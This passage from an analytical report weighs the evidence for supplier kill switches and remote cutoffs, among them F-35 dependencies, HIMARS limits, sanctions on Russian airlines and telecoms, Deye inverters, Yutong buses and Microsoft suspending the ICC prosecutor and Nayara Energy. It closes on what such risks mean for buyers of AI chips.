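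The reported passages are about monitoring and don't mention a remote shut-off. ASML could have strengthened its case by saying that it could disable a smuggled machine, but that would have alarmed its lawful customers. The argument would also have been weak, because a smuggler would disconnect the machine first, which would alert ASML but also cut off the channel it needed to send the command.

ASML's monitoring presumably doesn't cover retired machines or loose components. Anonymous US officials accused ASML of shipping EUV-related equipment to China but would not show Bloomberg any documents. ASML denies the accusation. According to Gilli and colleagues, Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine, partly by studying components from older models.

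## Do fighter aircraft, missiles and airliners have kill switches?

In March 2025, newspapers across Europe reported that the United States might be able to remotely switch off its allies' F-35 stealth fighters, much as ASML had reportedly said it could do with its machines in Taiwan. The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the US military and for 19 foreign partners and customers. President Donald Trump had just suspended military aid to Ukraine, and governments that had bought the jet wondered what he could do to them.

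The claim that the F-35 has a kill switch rested on very little evidence. *Do US F-35 jets have a 'kill switch'?* (Watling, 2025) reports that Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the switch was "more than just a rumour" but did not explain what he meant. Hensoldt does not build the F-35, and it makes radar equipment for a European competitor, the Eurofighter. Schranzhofer also made a more serious point, that the United States could ground the jets much more easily by blocking access to software it controls.

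Denials followed quickly. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could remotely control or block the aircraft. Lockheed Martin then emailed journalists to point out the Belgian and Swiss statements, according to *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* by the defence site TWZ (The War Zone). The Pentagon office that runs the programme at first told TWZ only that "well-established agreements" let every operator sustain its aircraft. On 18 March it said outright, "There is no kill switch," according to Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025).

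Vansina carefully claimed only to have no indication of a switch, which does not mean anyone had looked for one. Buyers could hardly rule one out by inspecting the jet, because they do not control its software. The programme office knows more, but like Nvidia it has an interest in keeping its customers. Still, the officials made specific statements on the record, while Schranzhofer gave no details. A year later, Trevithick (2026) still called the rumours "completely unsubstantiated" in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*. The evidence for an F-35 kill switch therefore belongs in the lowest grade, suspicion.

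The speed limits on Ukraine's Starshield terminals revived discussion of kill switches in October 2026. Marinero, in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, took them to show that an outside authority can throttle a weapon remotely. That holds for a weapon steered through a satellite service, but the limits are weak evidence about a piloted jet, which doesn't need a connection to stay in the air.

### How quickly would an F-35 fleet feel a cut-off?

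No one who denied that there was a kill switch promised that the aircraft would work well without American help. The Swiss ministry admitted that no advanced Western fighter is fully independent of American secure data links and GPS. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that there was no electronic switch, but told Breaking Defense that the jets "would quickly be hobbled" without maintenance support, spare parts and access to US networks. How quickly this happens depends on which of these the Americans withdraw.

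The logistics network gets the most attention, though losing it would probably do the least immediate harm. It tracks the condition of each aircraft's parts, orders spares and helps to plan missions. A newer version, ODIN, is gradually replacing the original, ALIS. Defense News (2016) described a system in which each squadron had a server that sent data to a national server, which passed it to a single global hub. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warned that a failure at the hub could take the entire fleet offline. The programme's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, said there was "absolutely" no truth in this.

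Bogdan had the better argument about whether the jets could fly without connecting to the network. A squadron could store its own records for about 30 days without connecting, and the Pentagon told the GAO that the whole fleet could operate that long with maintainers tracking their work offline. The 30-day limit applied to storing records, and the aircraft had no timer counting down. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the US Air Force's supply and maintenance command, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. She said she could fuel a jet and replace a part without ALIS, provided she had the part, but she would eventually have to report what she had used to get another. These figures describe the network in 2016, and ODIN may behave differently.

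Mission data could matter much sooner. Before a sortie, crews load the aircraft with files that describe enemy radars and air defences. The jet uses them to identify what its sensors pick up and to show the pilot a "blue line", the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect it. An American-led unit in the United States programs and tests these files for most foreign operators, who pay for the work. US policy forbids these operators to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The defence analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says that in 2009 the Americans refused Britain's request for its own reprogramming laboratory.

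If new files stopped coming, the old ones would stay useful until the enemy's radars changed. A country might hardly notice for months in peacetime, but if it were at war with an opponent who changed frequencies every week, it would notice almost at once, and Pettyjohn thought its aircraft would be "much more likely to be shot down".

A country cut off from American support could fly its F-35s only as long as its spare parts lasted. TWZ reports that many of the jet's electronic boxes are sealed for export-control reasons, so operators have to send them back to designated facilities, and nobody in the user's country knows how to repair them. Even with full American support, the jets are often unable to perform their missions. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in the 2025 financial year the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions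 44% of the time, down from 67% four years earlier, and all of them only 25% of the time. The causes include parts shortages, corrosion, and software delays that left new jets unable to do their jobs. A country cut off from supplies would start at roughly this level of readiness and get worse.

An air force cut off from F-35 support could fly on its stocks of parts, then strip some jets to repair others. A small air force would run out sooner because it has fewer jets to strip, but nobody has published a good estimate of how long this would last. An expert told Fortune (2025) that if relations soured, delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) predicts "a gradual erosion of capability". Gradual erosion seems more plausible for the ability to fly. The expert's view seems more plausible for the ability to fight, because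 an F-35 that enemy radar can detect and identify has lost much of its value.

Washington could act faster by blocking a country's access to American military satellites. This would immediately cut off communications beyond the horizon and affect much more than the F-35. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, pointed out that if a country also relies on the United States for targeting, satellites and munitions, mission data "isn't your main problem".

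### Could an operator break free?

Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast in February 2026 that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". He meant that an operator could remove the maker's restrictions and load its own software, but he didn't say how.

The Aviationist doubts that an operator could alter the F-35's software. Military aircraft of this kind normally check a cryptographic signature before running any code, so the operator would need the signing keys, as well as the means to build and test a new version safely. The details of the F-35's protection are secret, and the article infers them from standard practice. Trevithick's objection is simpler and harder to overcome. Altering the software would not produce spare parts, and might well provoke the Americans into stopping deliveries if they hadn't already.

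Israel is the only operator known to have negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and carry out the deepest level of maintenance itself. It still has to get parts from abroad. Tuinman was not very worried, because he thought an F-35 without updates was still better than other fighters.

The United States has expelled one country, Turkey, from the F-35 programme. It did so in 2019, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and it blocked the delivery of jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for. Turkey had no F-35s at home, so its case shows that the United States will refuse to hand over aircraft, but not how an existing fleet would fare if the United States cut off support.

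Cutting off support for an ally's fleet would be a much bigger step. According to TWZ, deliberately disrupting a customer's jets through the network would breach the contract and could endanger other operators. Vansina noted that spare parts circulate between user countries and many suppliers are foreign, so the United States would come into conflict with companies it depends on. Canada and Portugal were publicly reconsidering the F-35 within weeks of the rumours, though no one had yet cut off support.

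### The launchers that could not fire long-range missiles

In 2022 the United States reportedly altered HIMARS launchers, trucks that fire guided rockets, before sending them to Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 186 miles. *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* (Trevithick, 2022) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of the change, which relied on unnamed officials. The rockets Ukraine had received reach at least 43 miles. By late November the Pentagon had sent or promised 38 launchers.

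The United States was already refusing to supply ATACMS because it feared that strikes deep inside Russia would widen the war. DW also reported that the alteration mattered only if Ukraine obtained the missile elsewhere. Eight other countries had it, but they would have needed American permission to pass it on. The officials said they worried that Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons, so the alteration was an extra safeguard in case both the promise and the export rules failed.

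Nobody has explained how it worked. Trevithick suggests that the Americans may have installed a version of the software without the ATACMS functions. A physical block would have been harder, because the missile's pod has the same outside dimensions as a pod of ordinary rockets. He also speculates that the software might reject target coordinates inside Russia, but there is no evidence that it did.

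The Pentagon's spokesman neither confirmed nor denied the report, declining to discuss the configuration of equipment given to partners. The evidence for it is better than the evidence in the Melitopol harvester case, because several officials gave the newspaper a coherent reason for their own government's decision. But the officials are anonymous, and no Ukrainian crew is known to have tested the block.

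A limit of this kind is not a kill switch, because the launcher still fires its ordinary rockets and nobody has to send it a signal. The United States did not have to make any decision during a battle, but it would have had to get access to the launchers again to remove the limit. US policy changed, and Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, so at least some of its launchers could use them by then.

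The Americans also limited Ukrainian strikes by withholding intelligence, which needed no engineering. From 2022, officers at a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany, gave Ukraine the coordinates of Russian forces, according to a New York Times investigation that the news agency BGNES republished in translation. At first they gave no coordinates for targets inside Russia, so Ukraine had to find those with its own intelligence. Washington later relaxed this rule simply by changing its orders.

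### Did Washington pause support for Ukraine's F-16 jammers?

European countries gave Ukraine its F-16s, which are older American fighters. Some of them carry the AN/ALQ-131, a pod that jams enemy radars with radio signals. When the Russians change their radar frequencies, someone has to reprogram the pod, or it jams the wrong frequencies.

The US Air Force's own published account confirms that American specialists did this work. Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum* describes how the 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron took on the job in 2024, before the first jets arrived. The squadron had never handled this version of the pod, which the US military does not own. Its engineers worked out the system in two weeks from Danish and Norwegian data, then went to a partner country's laboratory to write and test a new data file. They planned to keep updating the file with feedback from Ukrainian combat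 missions.

The pause in support for the jammers is harder to confirm. The United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing on 3 March 2025 and lifted the suspension on 11 March, according to CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?* Between those dates, Forbes published an article about the jammers, which other outlets interpreted differently. RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025) said that the support had stopped, while a Norwegian report, Digi.no's *Ukraina-donerte F-16-fly mister evnen til å jamme russiske radarer*, said that it was expected to stop. Watling said only that Washington could decline to update the pods.

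No official is known to have confirmed that the squadron stopped work. A suspension of all military aid would normally have covered this work, so the squadron probably paused, but the pause may have lasted only about a week. The pods kept working in the meantime. Ukrainian News said their programs were in danger of becoming obsolete, but a week is probably too short for that to have mattered much. No public account describes a mission that failed because a pod lacked an update.

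By May the Americans were increasing their support. The State Department approved a possible sale of F-16 training and maintenance worth $310.5 million, according to DSCA's *Ukraine* (2025), a notice from the Pentagon's arms-sales agency. The US Air Force confirmed that it had sent Ukraine retired F-16s to strip for parts (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *US confirms sending decommissioned F-16s to Ukraine for spare parts support*). This support kept the jets flying, but it also meant that Ukraine still depended on American help. When the White House threatened late in 2025 to withhold help unless Ukraine accepted a peace plan, Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* listed the jammers among the things at risk.

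Euromaidan Press did not know whether a European air force could take over the reprogramming. The squadron's story gives some reason to think one could, since the pods, much of the data and the laboratory all came from Europe. France had also promised Ukraine Mirage 2000 jets with their own jammers, though only a handful had arrived.

### Exocets and hidden chips

The oldest of these stories is about the Exocet, a French anti-ship missile that Argentina used against the British fleet in the 1982 Falklands War. Ali Magoudi, a former psychoanalyst of President François Mitterrand, wrote in a 2005 book that Mitterrand had complained to him about Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. She had supposedly demanded the codes to disable Argentina's missiles and threatened a nuclear strike on Argentina if France refused.

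This is one man's recollection of a private conversation, published 23 years later, after Mitterrand had died. It also fits poorly with the events of the war, because Magoudi places the conversation shortly after an Exocet hit HMS Sheffield in early May, and Exocets later hit the Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May and HMS Glamorgan on 12 June. Once in flight, an Exocet finds its target with its own radar, and there is no known way to send it a command. If France gave Britain "codes", they may have been details of that radar, which would have helped British ships to decoy the missile. France's embargo had a clearer effect, because Argentina had received only five air-launched Exocets when deliveries stopped and could not get more.

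Claims about kill switches in chips are closer to what people now fear from AI hardware, but the evidence for them is no better. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted an anonymous American defence contractor who said that a "European chip maker" had recently built microprocessors with a kill switch that could be triggered remotely. He said French defence firms had used the chips in military equipment so that the French could disable it if it fell into hostile hands. The magazine could not confirm this independently, and the contractor named neither the chip nor its maker.

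Adee's other example was a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an Israeli air raid on a suspected nuclear site in September 2007. Bloggers speculated that the radar's commercial processors contained a back door, and that someone had sent a code to shut them down. Ordinary jamming could have produced the same result. *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (2018), a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, still called the story a rumour.

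In December 2007 the Pentagon's research agency released details of a three-year programme, Trust in Integrated Circuits, to find a reliable way of telling whether someone had tampered with a chip (Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*). The programme is good evidence that the Pentagon thought a hidden switch was possible and could not yet be sure of finding one, but it does not support the stories about the French chips or the Syrian radar.

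### Jets that outlived their suppliers

Iran and Venezuela still had some of their American fighter jets in service in March 2025, long after losing official supplies, according to an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express in RBC-Ukraine's *How long can Ukraine's F-16s last without US support?* (2025). Iran received 79 F-14s before relations broke down and has had no official supplies for decades. Venezuela lost access to F-16 parts after an American embargo in 2005, and kept its jets in service by taking parts from other aircraft and buying on the grey market. Both jets are old designs that rely far less on software than the F-35 does, and jets in service may not be ready to fight.

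Russia's airlines faced a similar test on a much larger scale. In late February 2022 the European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia, and within days Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts and technical support. Russian airlines were then flying about 500 jets, worth roughly $10 billion, leased from foreign companies. The lessors had until 28 March to end the leases. Bermuda, where many of the jets were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness, which should have grounded them.

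Vladimir Putin signed a law on 14 March that let the airlines put the jets on Russia's register, and most of them kept flying, largely on domestic routes where no foreign court could seize them. AerCap, the biggest lessor, recovered 22 of its aircraft and lost 113. Like Agrotek in Melitopol, it still owned the machines and wanted them back. There is no sign that AerCap or any other lessor could lock the jets from abroad. A remote lock on an airliner would be frightening to certify, because a mistaken or malicious command might reach the plane in flight.

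The airlines got round the ban on parts in several ways. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot, the largest, had begun stripping parts from some jets for use in others, as the government had advised. A year later, Reuters found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines since May 2022, much of it through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Russian firms took over maintenance that Western firms had done, and in 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for repairs.

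The effect on passengers was smaller than many had predicted. Russian airlines carried about 111 million people in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 105 million in 2023, and returned to roughly the 2021 level by 2024. Some of the fall in 2022 happened because much of the world had closed its airspace to Russian planes and Russia had shut airports near Ukraine, not because parts were lacking. The newest jets were affected most. By late 2024, Russian media reported that around half of the country's Airbus A320neo-family aircraft were out of use, mainly because nobody in Russia could overhaul their American engines. Older models with simpler engines and plenty of second-hand parts did better.

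The effect of sanctions on safety is harder to judge. In 2022 the UN's civil aviation agency issued a formal warning about Russia's oversight of its airlines. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines A320 with a hydraulic fault ran low on fuel and landed in a wheat field in Siberia, where everyone survived. Hydraulic faults also happen to well-maintained jets, though, and the crew chose to divert to a distant airport. The Antonov An-24 that crashed in July 2025, killing all 48 people on board, was a Soviet design that had never depended on Boeing or Airbus. Sanctions could still have played an indirect part, since an airline that cannot buy new aircraft keeps its old ones for longer. Accidents are rare enough that maintenance could decline for years before the number of deaths noticeably rose.

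The people in Moscow who kept these jets flying had time to adapt, unlike the Ukrainian commanders near Kherson who lost Starlink in 2022. An airline that loses its supplier can use up its stocks, find a middleman and choose which jets to strip for parts. Withholding spare parts therefore won't help a supplier who wants to stop an attack this week.

Withholding deliveries puts slow pressure on an operator, which suits a supplier who wants to bargain. The supplier can resume deliveries before much has broken, as the United States did with Ukraine after eight days, and the operator's position gets a little worse with each week of delay. But the pressure does little good if the operator finds new suppliers before giving in. Russia could keep its older airliners supplied this way fairly easily because thousands of similar aircraft fly elsewhere and traders deal in their parts. An F-35 operator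 would have no such market, and it could not get mission data for a new enemy radar by stripping another jet.

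## Have suppliers of telecom, power and office systems cut off customers abroad?

Russia's mobile operators lost Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden as suppliers in the same year that Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying the country's airlines. The airlines could strip one jet to repair another, but the operators could not get new software updates by stripping old equipment. Nokia and Ericsson had made close to half of the country's base stations, the radio units that phones connect to, according to Mukherjee and Marrow (2022), in *Russian mobile calls, internet seen deteriorating after Nokia, Ericsson leave*.

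Suppliers of telecom equipment, solar power equipment and office software have cut off customers abroad since 2022. Most did so by ending support or closing an account, neither of which requires a kill switch.

### What a telecom supplier can reach

A mobile operator owns its equipment but often relies on the supplier to keep it running. The supplier's engineers may log in from abroad to trace a fault, and with enough access they could also change settings or shut equipment down. The operator can block that connection, but it then has to trace faults itself. Suppliers also sell extra capacity and features as software licences. When a licence lapses, the equipment may lose a function or carry on without further updates, depending on its design.

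Software updates are the hardest of these links for an operator to cut. An operator that blocks remote access still needs to install the supplier's code, and has little chance of finding a harmful function hidden in it. If the operator refuses the updates, known flaws in its equipment go unfixed.

This kind of access is why American officials and some of their allies have argued for more than a decade that Beijing could order Huawei, the Chinese telecom maker, to spy through foreign networks or disable them. *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry* (2024), a study by the German foreign policy institute DGAP, describes Huawei's ownership as opaque and its work with the Chinese authorities as close. That is a good reason for a buyer to be careful, but the claim that Huawei would shut down a foreign customer's network is still a suspicion, because there is no known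 public case of it doing so.

Huawei took milder steps in Russia, under pressure from Washington. It was the largest supplier there in 2021, with more than a third of the market. Mukherjee and Marrow's sources said that Huawei stopped selling new network equipment when the United States began sanctioning Russia, but kept updating and maintaining what it had already sold. The German study found, however, that Huawei still shipped about 12,000 batches of equipment and components directly to Russia in 2022. According to the study, Huawei stopped signing new contracts for equipment containing American technology because it feared secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country.

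### How Western suppliers left Russia's networks

Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, left Russia abruptly. Its *The War in Ukraine* (2023) reproduces the company's announcement of 3 March 2022 that it was stopping all sales and services there. In June it decided to leave permanently and offered to refund prepaid software and services where the law allowed. The Russian government had banned exports of telecom equipment already in the country, hoping to make Western firms sell their stock to Russian companies, but Cisco destroyed its stock. The Russian state news agency TASS valued the destroyed stock at 1.86 billion roubles, about $23 million, and said that most of it was spare parts.

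Nokia and Ericsson took until the end of 2022 to leave Russia, partly because Western governments did not want Russian civilians to lose phone service. When Nokia announced its exit in April, it said those governments were worried about critical networks failing (Nokia, 2022). Sweden then gave Ericsson exemptions from the sanctions so that it could supply software and technical support to civilian mobile networks until the end of December (Ericsson, 2022). RTÉ reported that Ericsson had applied for 12 permits and received seven. Nokia requested four licences and is known to have received only one. A month after the invasion, the United States also made an exception for the software and equipment that people need to send messages.

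The Swedish permits resembled an expiring licence, since support ended on a fixed date. But they applied only to Ericsson, and the base stations kept working in January. There is no known report of Cisco, Nokia or Ericsson shutting down a working Russian network. According to the German study, operators remained free to use anything they had already bought, but had to handle most repairs themselves.

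Russian operators had more than eight months between the announcements of April 2022 and the end of updates, and they had begun stockpiling before that. MegaFon, one of the four big operators, spent $42 million on equipment and components in the first months of the year. Going to court helped the operators much less. Tele2, which belongs to the state-controlled Rostelecom, sued Ericsson and its local supplier in November 2022. Tele2 said it had ordered most of the missing equipment long before the sanctions, according to Capacity Media's *Russia's Tele2 opens lawsuit against Ericsson*.

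The Swedish authorities refused export permits for that equipment in May 2023, and the Russian court accepted this as a reason not to order delivery. Tele2 had asked for a penalty of €4.1 million (Sundries' *Swedish authorities ban Ericsson from supplying equipment to Russia*, 2023). The court awarded €490,671 against the local supplier for late deliveries, and later cut that to €380,105. Tele2 also sued Nokia for 478 million roubles but dropped the case (Developing Telecoms' *Tele2 Russia withdraws case against Nokia*).

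Forecasts for the networks varied widely. Leonid Konik, who runs a Russian IT publication, told Reuters in December 2022 that if the situation lasted for years, coverage might shrink to the big cities and richest suburbs, as in the late 1990s. The German study concluded in March 2024 that the existing infrastructure could serve the economy normally for at least another decade. By then, operators had cut installations of new base stations by more than 60% and were using their stocks for repairs.

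Smuggled equipment also helped Russian operators. Kovalchuk's *Russian-owned German company Glotech imported Nokia and Ericsson telecommunications equipment* describes a single shipment in September 2024 with enough Ericsson equipment for 150 to 200 base stations. She also reports that equipment costs in Russia rose by an average of 50% and that operators put off 5G networks until the end of the decade. Withdrawing support seems to have held back the growth of Russia's networks far more than it damaged existing service.

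The German study found that new equipment from the leading makers contains GPS trackers, which the makers use to check compliance with export controls. Official distributors avoid Russian orders for fear of losing their status. But Russian operators' foreign affiliates install the new equipment themselves and send their used equipment, which the makers generally no longer track, to Russia. If only new AI chips had location verification, older chips could still be diverted in the same way.

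### Inverters that stopped and a bus that might

In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working for some American homeowners. An inverter turns the direct current from panels and batteries into the alternating current that household appliances need, and a house off the grid can lose all its power without one. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, dates the shutdown to 15 November.

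The cause seems to have been a dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, reported that messages on the screens mentioned exclusivity agreements. The American brand Sol-Ark sells inverters built with Deye's hardware and software, and BornCity added a correction saying that no Sol-Ark units had stopped. The user-edited Rossmann Group wiki says Deye had an exclusive American distributor and disabled internet-connected units it thought had been imported unofficially.

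Deye gave a different account to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. It said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected any device. It added that its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters there without American safety certification. Deye's denial could be literally true even if the inverters did stop. Their software could have contained a rule that locked them if they were in the wrong country, without anyone sending a command, though Deye would still have been responsible for writing that rule.

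The evidence that some inverters stopped working is fairly good, although EG4 had an interest in embarrassing a rival and nobody has published a reliable count. It is less clear who decided to stop them, but Deye is the most likely candidate, and there is no sign that any government was involved. The owners apparently got no warning before the message appeared, and they were told to contact their dealer. They bore the consequences of a breach of contract between other companies. A manufacturer that can enforce a sales territory this way could use the same software to enforce a political boundary. The US communications regulator has since put foreign-made inverters on its list of restricted equipment (SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*).

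Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested two electric buses in a chamber inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. One was a new bus from Yutong of China and the other a three-year-old model from VDL of the Netherlands. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, and that Yutong could reach the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. The test is often mentioned alongside the Deye case, but no bus stopped in service and nobody is reported to have tried to stop one.

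Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. It showed that the manufacturer had access to an important system, but did not report sending a command that stopped the bus. Others tend to drop this caution when they repeat the finding. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, wrote that Yutong could disable the buses "remotely at will".

In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong says that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates cover comfort, displays and diagnostics but not control of the vehicle. Fortune (2025) reports that the Danish operator Movia pointed to later Norwegian findings that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Movia's point doesn't fully answer Ruter's, because cutting a bus's power would be enough to strand it, even without the control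 of steering and brakes needed to drive it from China.

Ruter kept its more than 100 Yutong buses. Each bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate it. Ruter also began adding a way to delay incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. An operator can take these measures because a bus still runs offline. Ruter expects them to become harder as buses gain driver assistance and their systems become more tightly connected.

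### How sanctions can close an account

A government that wants to cut off a foreign customer may not need access to the equipment, because it can forbid the supplier to serve that customer. Once the United States imposes full blocking sanctions on someone, American companies cannot legally provide that person with money, goods or services without the Treasury's permission. Officials don't have to specify which email accounts or machines to disable. The supplier's lawyers work out what the ban covers, and its staff disable the service with the same controls they use on customers who stop paying.

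Suppliers have reason to read such bans broadly, because violating one can bring penalties, while cutting off too many customers risks only lost sales and a lawsuit. Singh, in *U.S., Microsoft reach settlement over tech firm's sanctions violations*, reports that Microsoft agreed to pay about $3 million over more than 1,300 self-disclosed apparent violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia. That sum is trivial for Microsoft, but a deliberate violation can bring much larger fines and even prison.

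Microsoft has also withdrawn services from part of a foreign government without being told to. In 2025 it disabled a set of services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reviewing allegations in The Guardian about an Israeli military unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The case shows that a cloud supplier can disable chosen services for one unit of a ministry without affecting the rest of the ministry's services.

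### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a war crimes court in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a few months earlier. Lawyers quickly saw that the sanctions might affect the court's technology. Within three weeks, Thorne (2025) examined in *Artificial Sanctions* what they could mean for the court's use of AI and digital evidence.

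In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The story, which De Martin (2025) reproduced on a mailing list, cited members of the court's staff. Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment. The agency also reported that British banks had blocked Khan's accounts.

Microsoft has described these events in several ways. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had stayed in contact with the court from February until Khan's "disconnection", but did not say who had disconnected him. It also said that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Smith repeated this in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The statement could be true even if one person lost his account, because Microsoft's customer was the court.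 A summary of a New York Times article by Satariano and Smialek (2025) says that Microsoft did suspend the account, and that the company said it had decided this in consultation with the court. Microsoft also said it had since changed its policies.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's service, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). One MP replied that once the United States had sanctioned Khan, Microsoft "had to follow and he was cut off". "We did," Milward answered, and added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the court and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction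 evidence*.

It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disabled the account. Either way, the cause was Trump's order, since the court had no other apparent reason to cut off its prosecutor's email. If the court had been discussing the matter with Microsoft since February, it had some warning. Khan switched to another provider, but only the US government or an American court could have lifted the ban.

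Milward also told the MPs that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, "we would not have a business for very long". He is probably right, but the MPs were worried about Microsoft being forced to cut customers off. A company's interest in keeping its customers offers little protection when its own government makes serving them illegal.

The court's position became much worse in 2026. In February a Guardian article, shared in Holburn's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026), described sanctioned judges losing credit cards and Google accounts. In September CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email provider, had dropped its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. Three days later *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), in the Russian outlet Vedomosti, reported that Microsoft had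 also stopped working with the court. These Russian reports need confirmation, because the court has a warrant out for Vladimir Putin.

On 9 October, the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court (ICC) and gave it and its supporters a six-month ultimatum (Anderson, *US sanctions against the ICC*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a ban on transactions with the court (AFP, *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing a Dutch newspaper, reports that the Treasury quietly issued a licence the same day, with no end date, allowing American IT companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026). If the report is accurate, the court has kept its software, but only for as long as Washington leaves the licence in place.

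### An Indian refiner loses Microsoft

The other case began on 18 July 2025, when the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to Outlook email, the Teams messaging service and data stored in Microsoft's cloud.

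Microsoft seems to have decided for itself how far the EU sanctions reached. There is no report of a European official telling it to suspend Nayara's services. Nayara blamed the company's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Still, EU sanctions bind companies based in the EU and business done there, so a global cloud company with European subsidiaries has real reason to worry, even when the customer is in India.

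Microsoft gave Nayara no advance warning and no time to arrange a replacement, Outlook Business reported. Nayara's licences were fully paid up, according to its statement in PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), but that did not stop Microsoft from blocking its access. Nayara turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, as a stopgap (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

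The refinery had to reduce output at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the reduction to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Nayara could refine oil without Outlook, although its staff would have found the business harder to run.

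Unlike Khan, Nayara could go to a court in its own country that had power over the supplier's local business. It petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, claiming breach of contract. WorldECR (2025) reports that the court issued notice on 28 July and that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. The court then closed the case, leaving Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

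Microsoft had restored Nayara's services before the hearing, so the case probably settled little about whether European sanctions can justify cutting off an Indian customer, though Nayara called the outcome a ruling in its favour. Microsoft said only that it was committed to its customers and was in talks with the European side (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). Nayara was still under sanctions when its email came back, so either Microsoft had read the rules too broadly at first or it decided that a fight in an Indian court was the greater risk.

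## How do buyers and rival governments respond to the fear of a switch?

Microsoft restored Nayara's email before the court hearing, but other foreign customers had seen how suddenly a supplier could cut them off. Even before it loses service, a worried customer can build a substitute, restrict the maker's access by law, demand a guarantee or refuse to buy. All of these cost somebody money, even if the feared cutoff never happens.

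### What a small risk is worth

Suppose a company is choosing between a foreign AI chip and a slower domestic one at the same price, and expects to use the chip for five years. If it puts the chance of the foreign chip being permanently cut off at 2% a year, the chance of a cut-off within those five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%.

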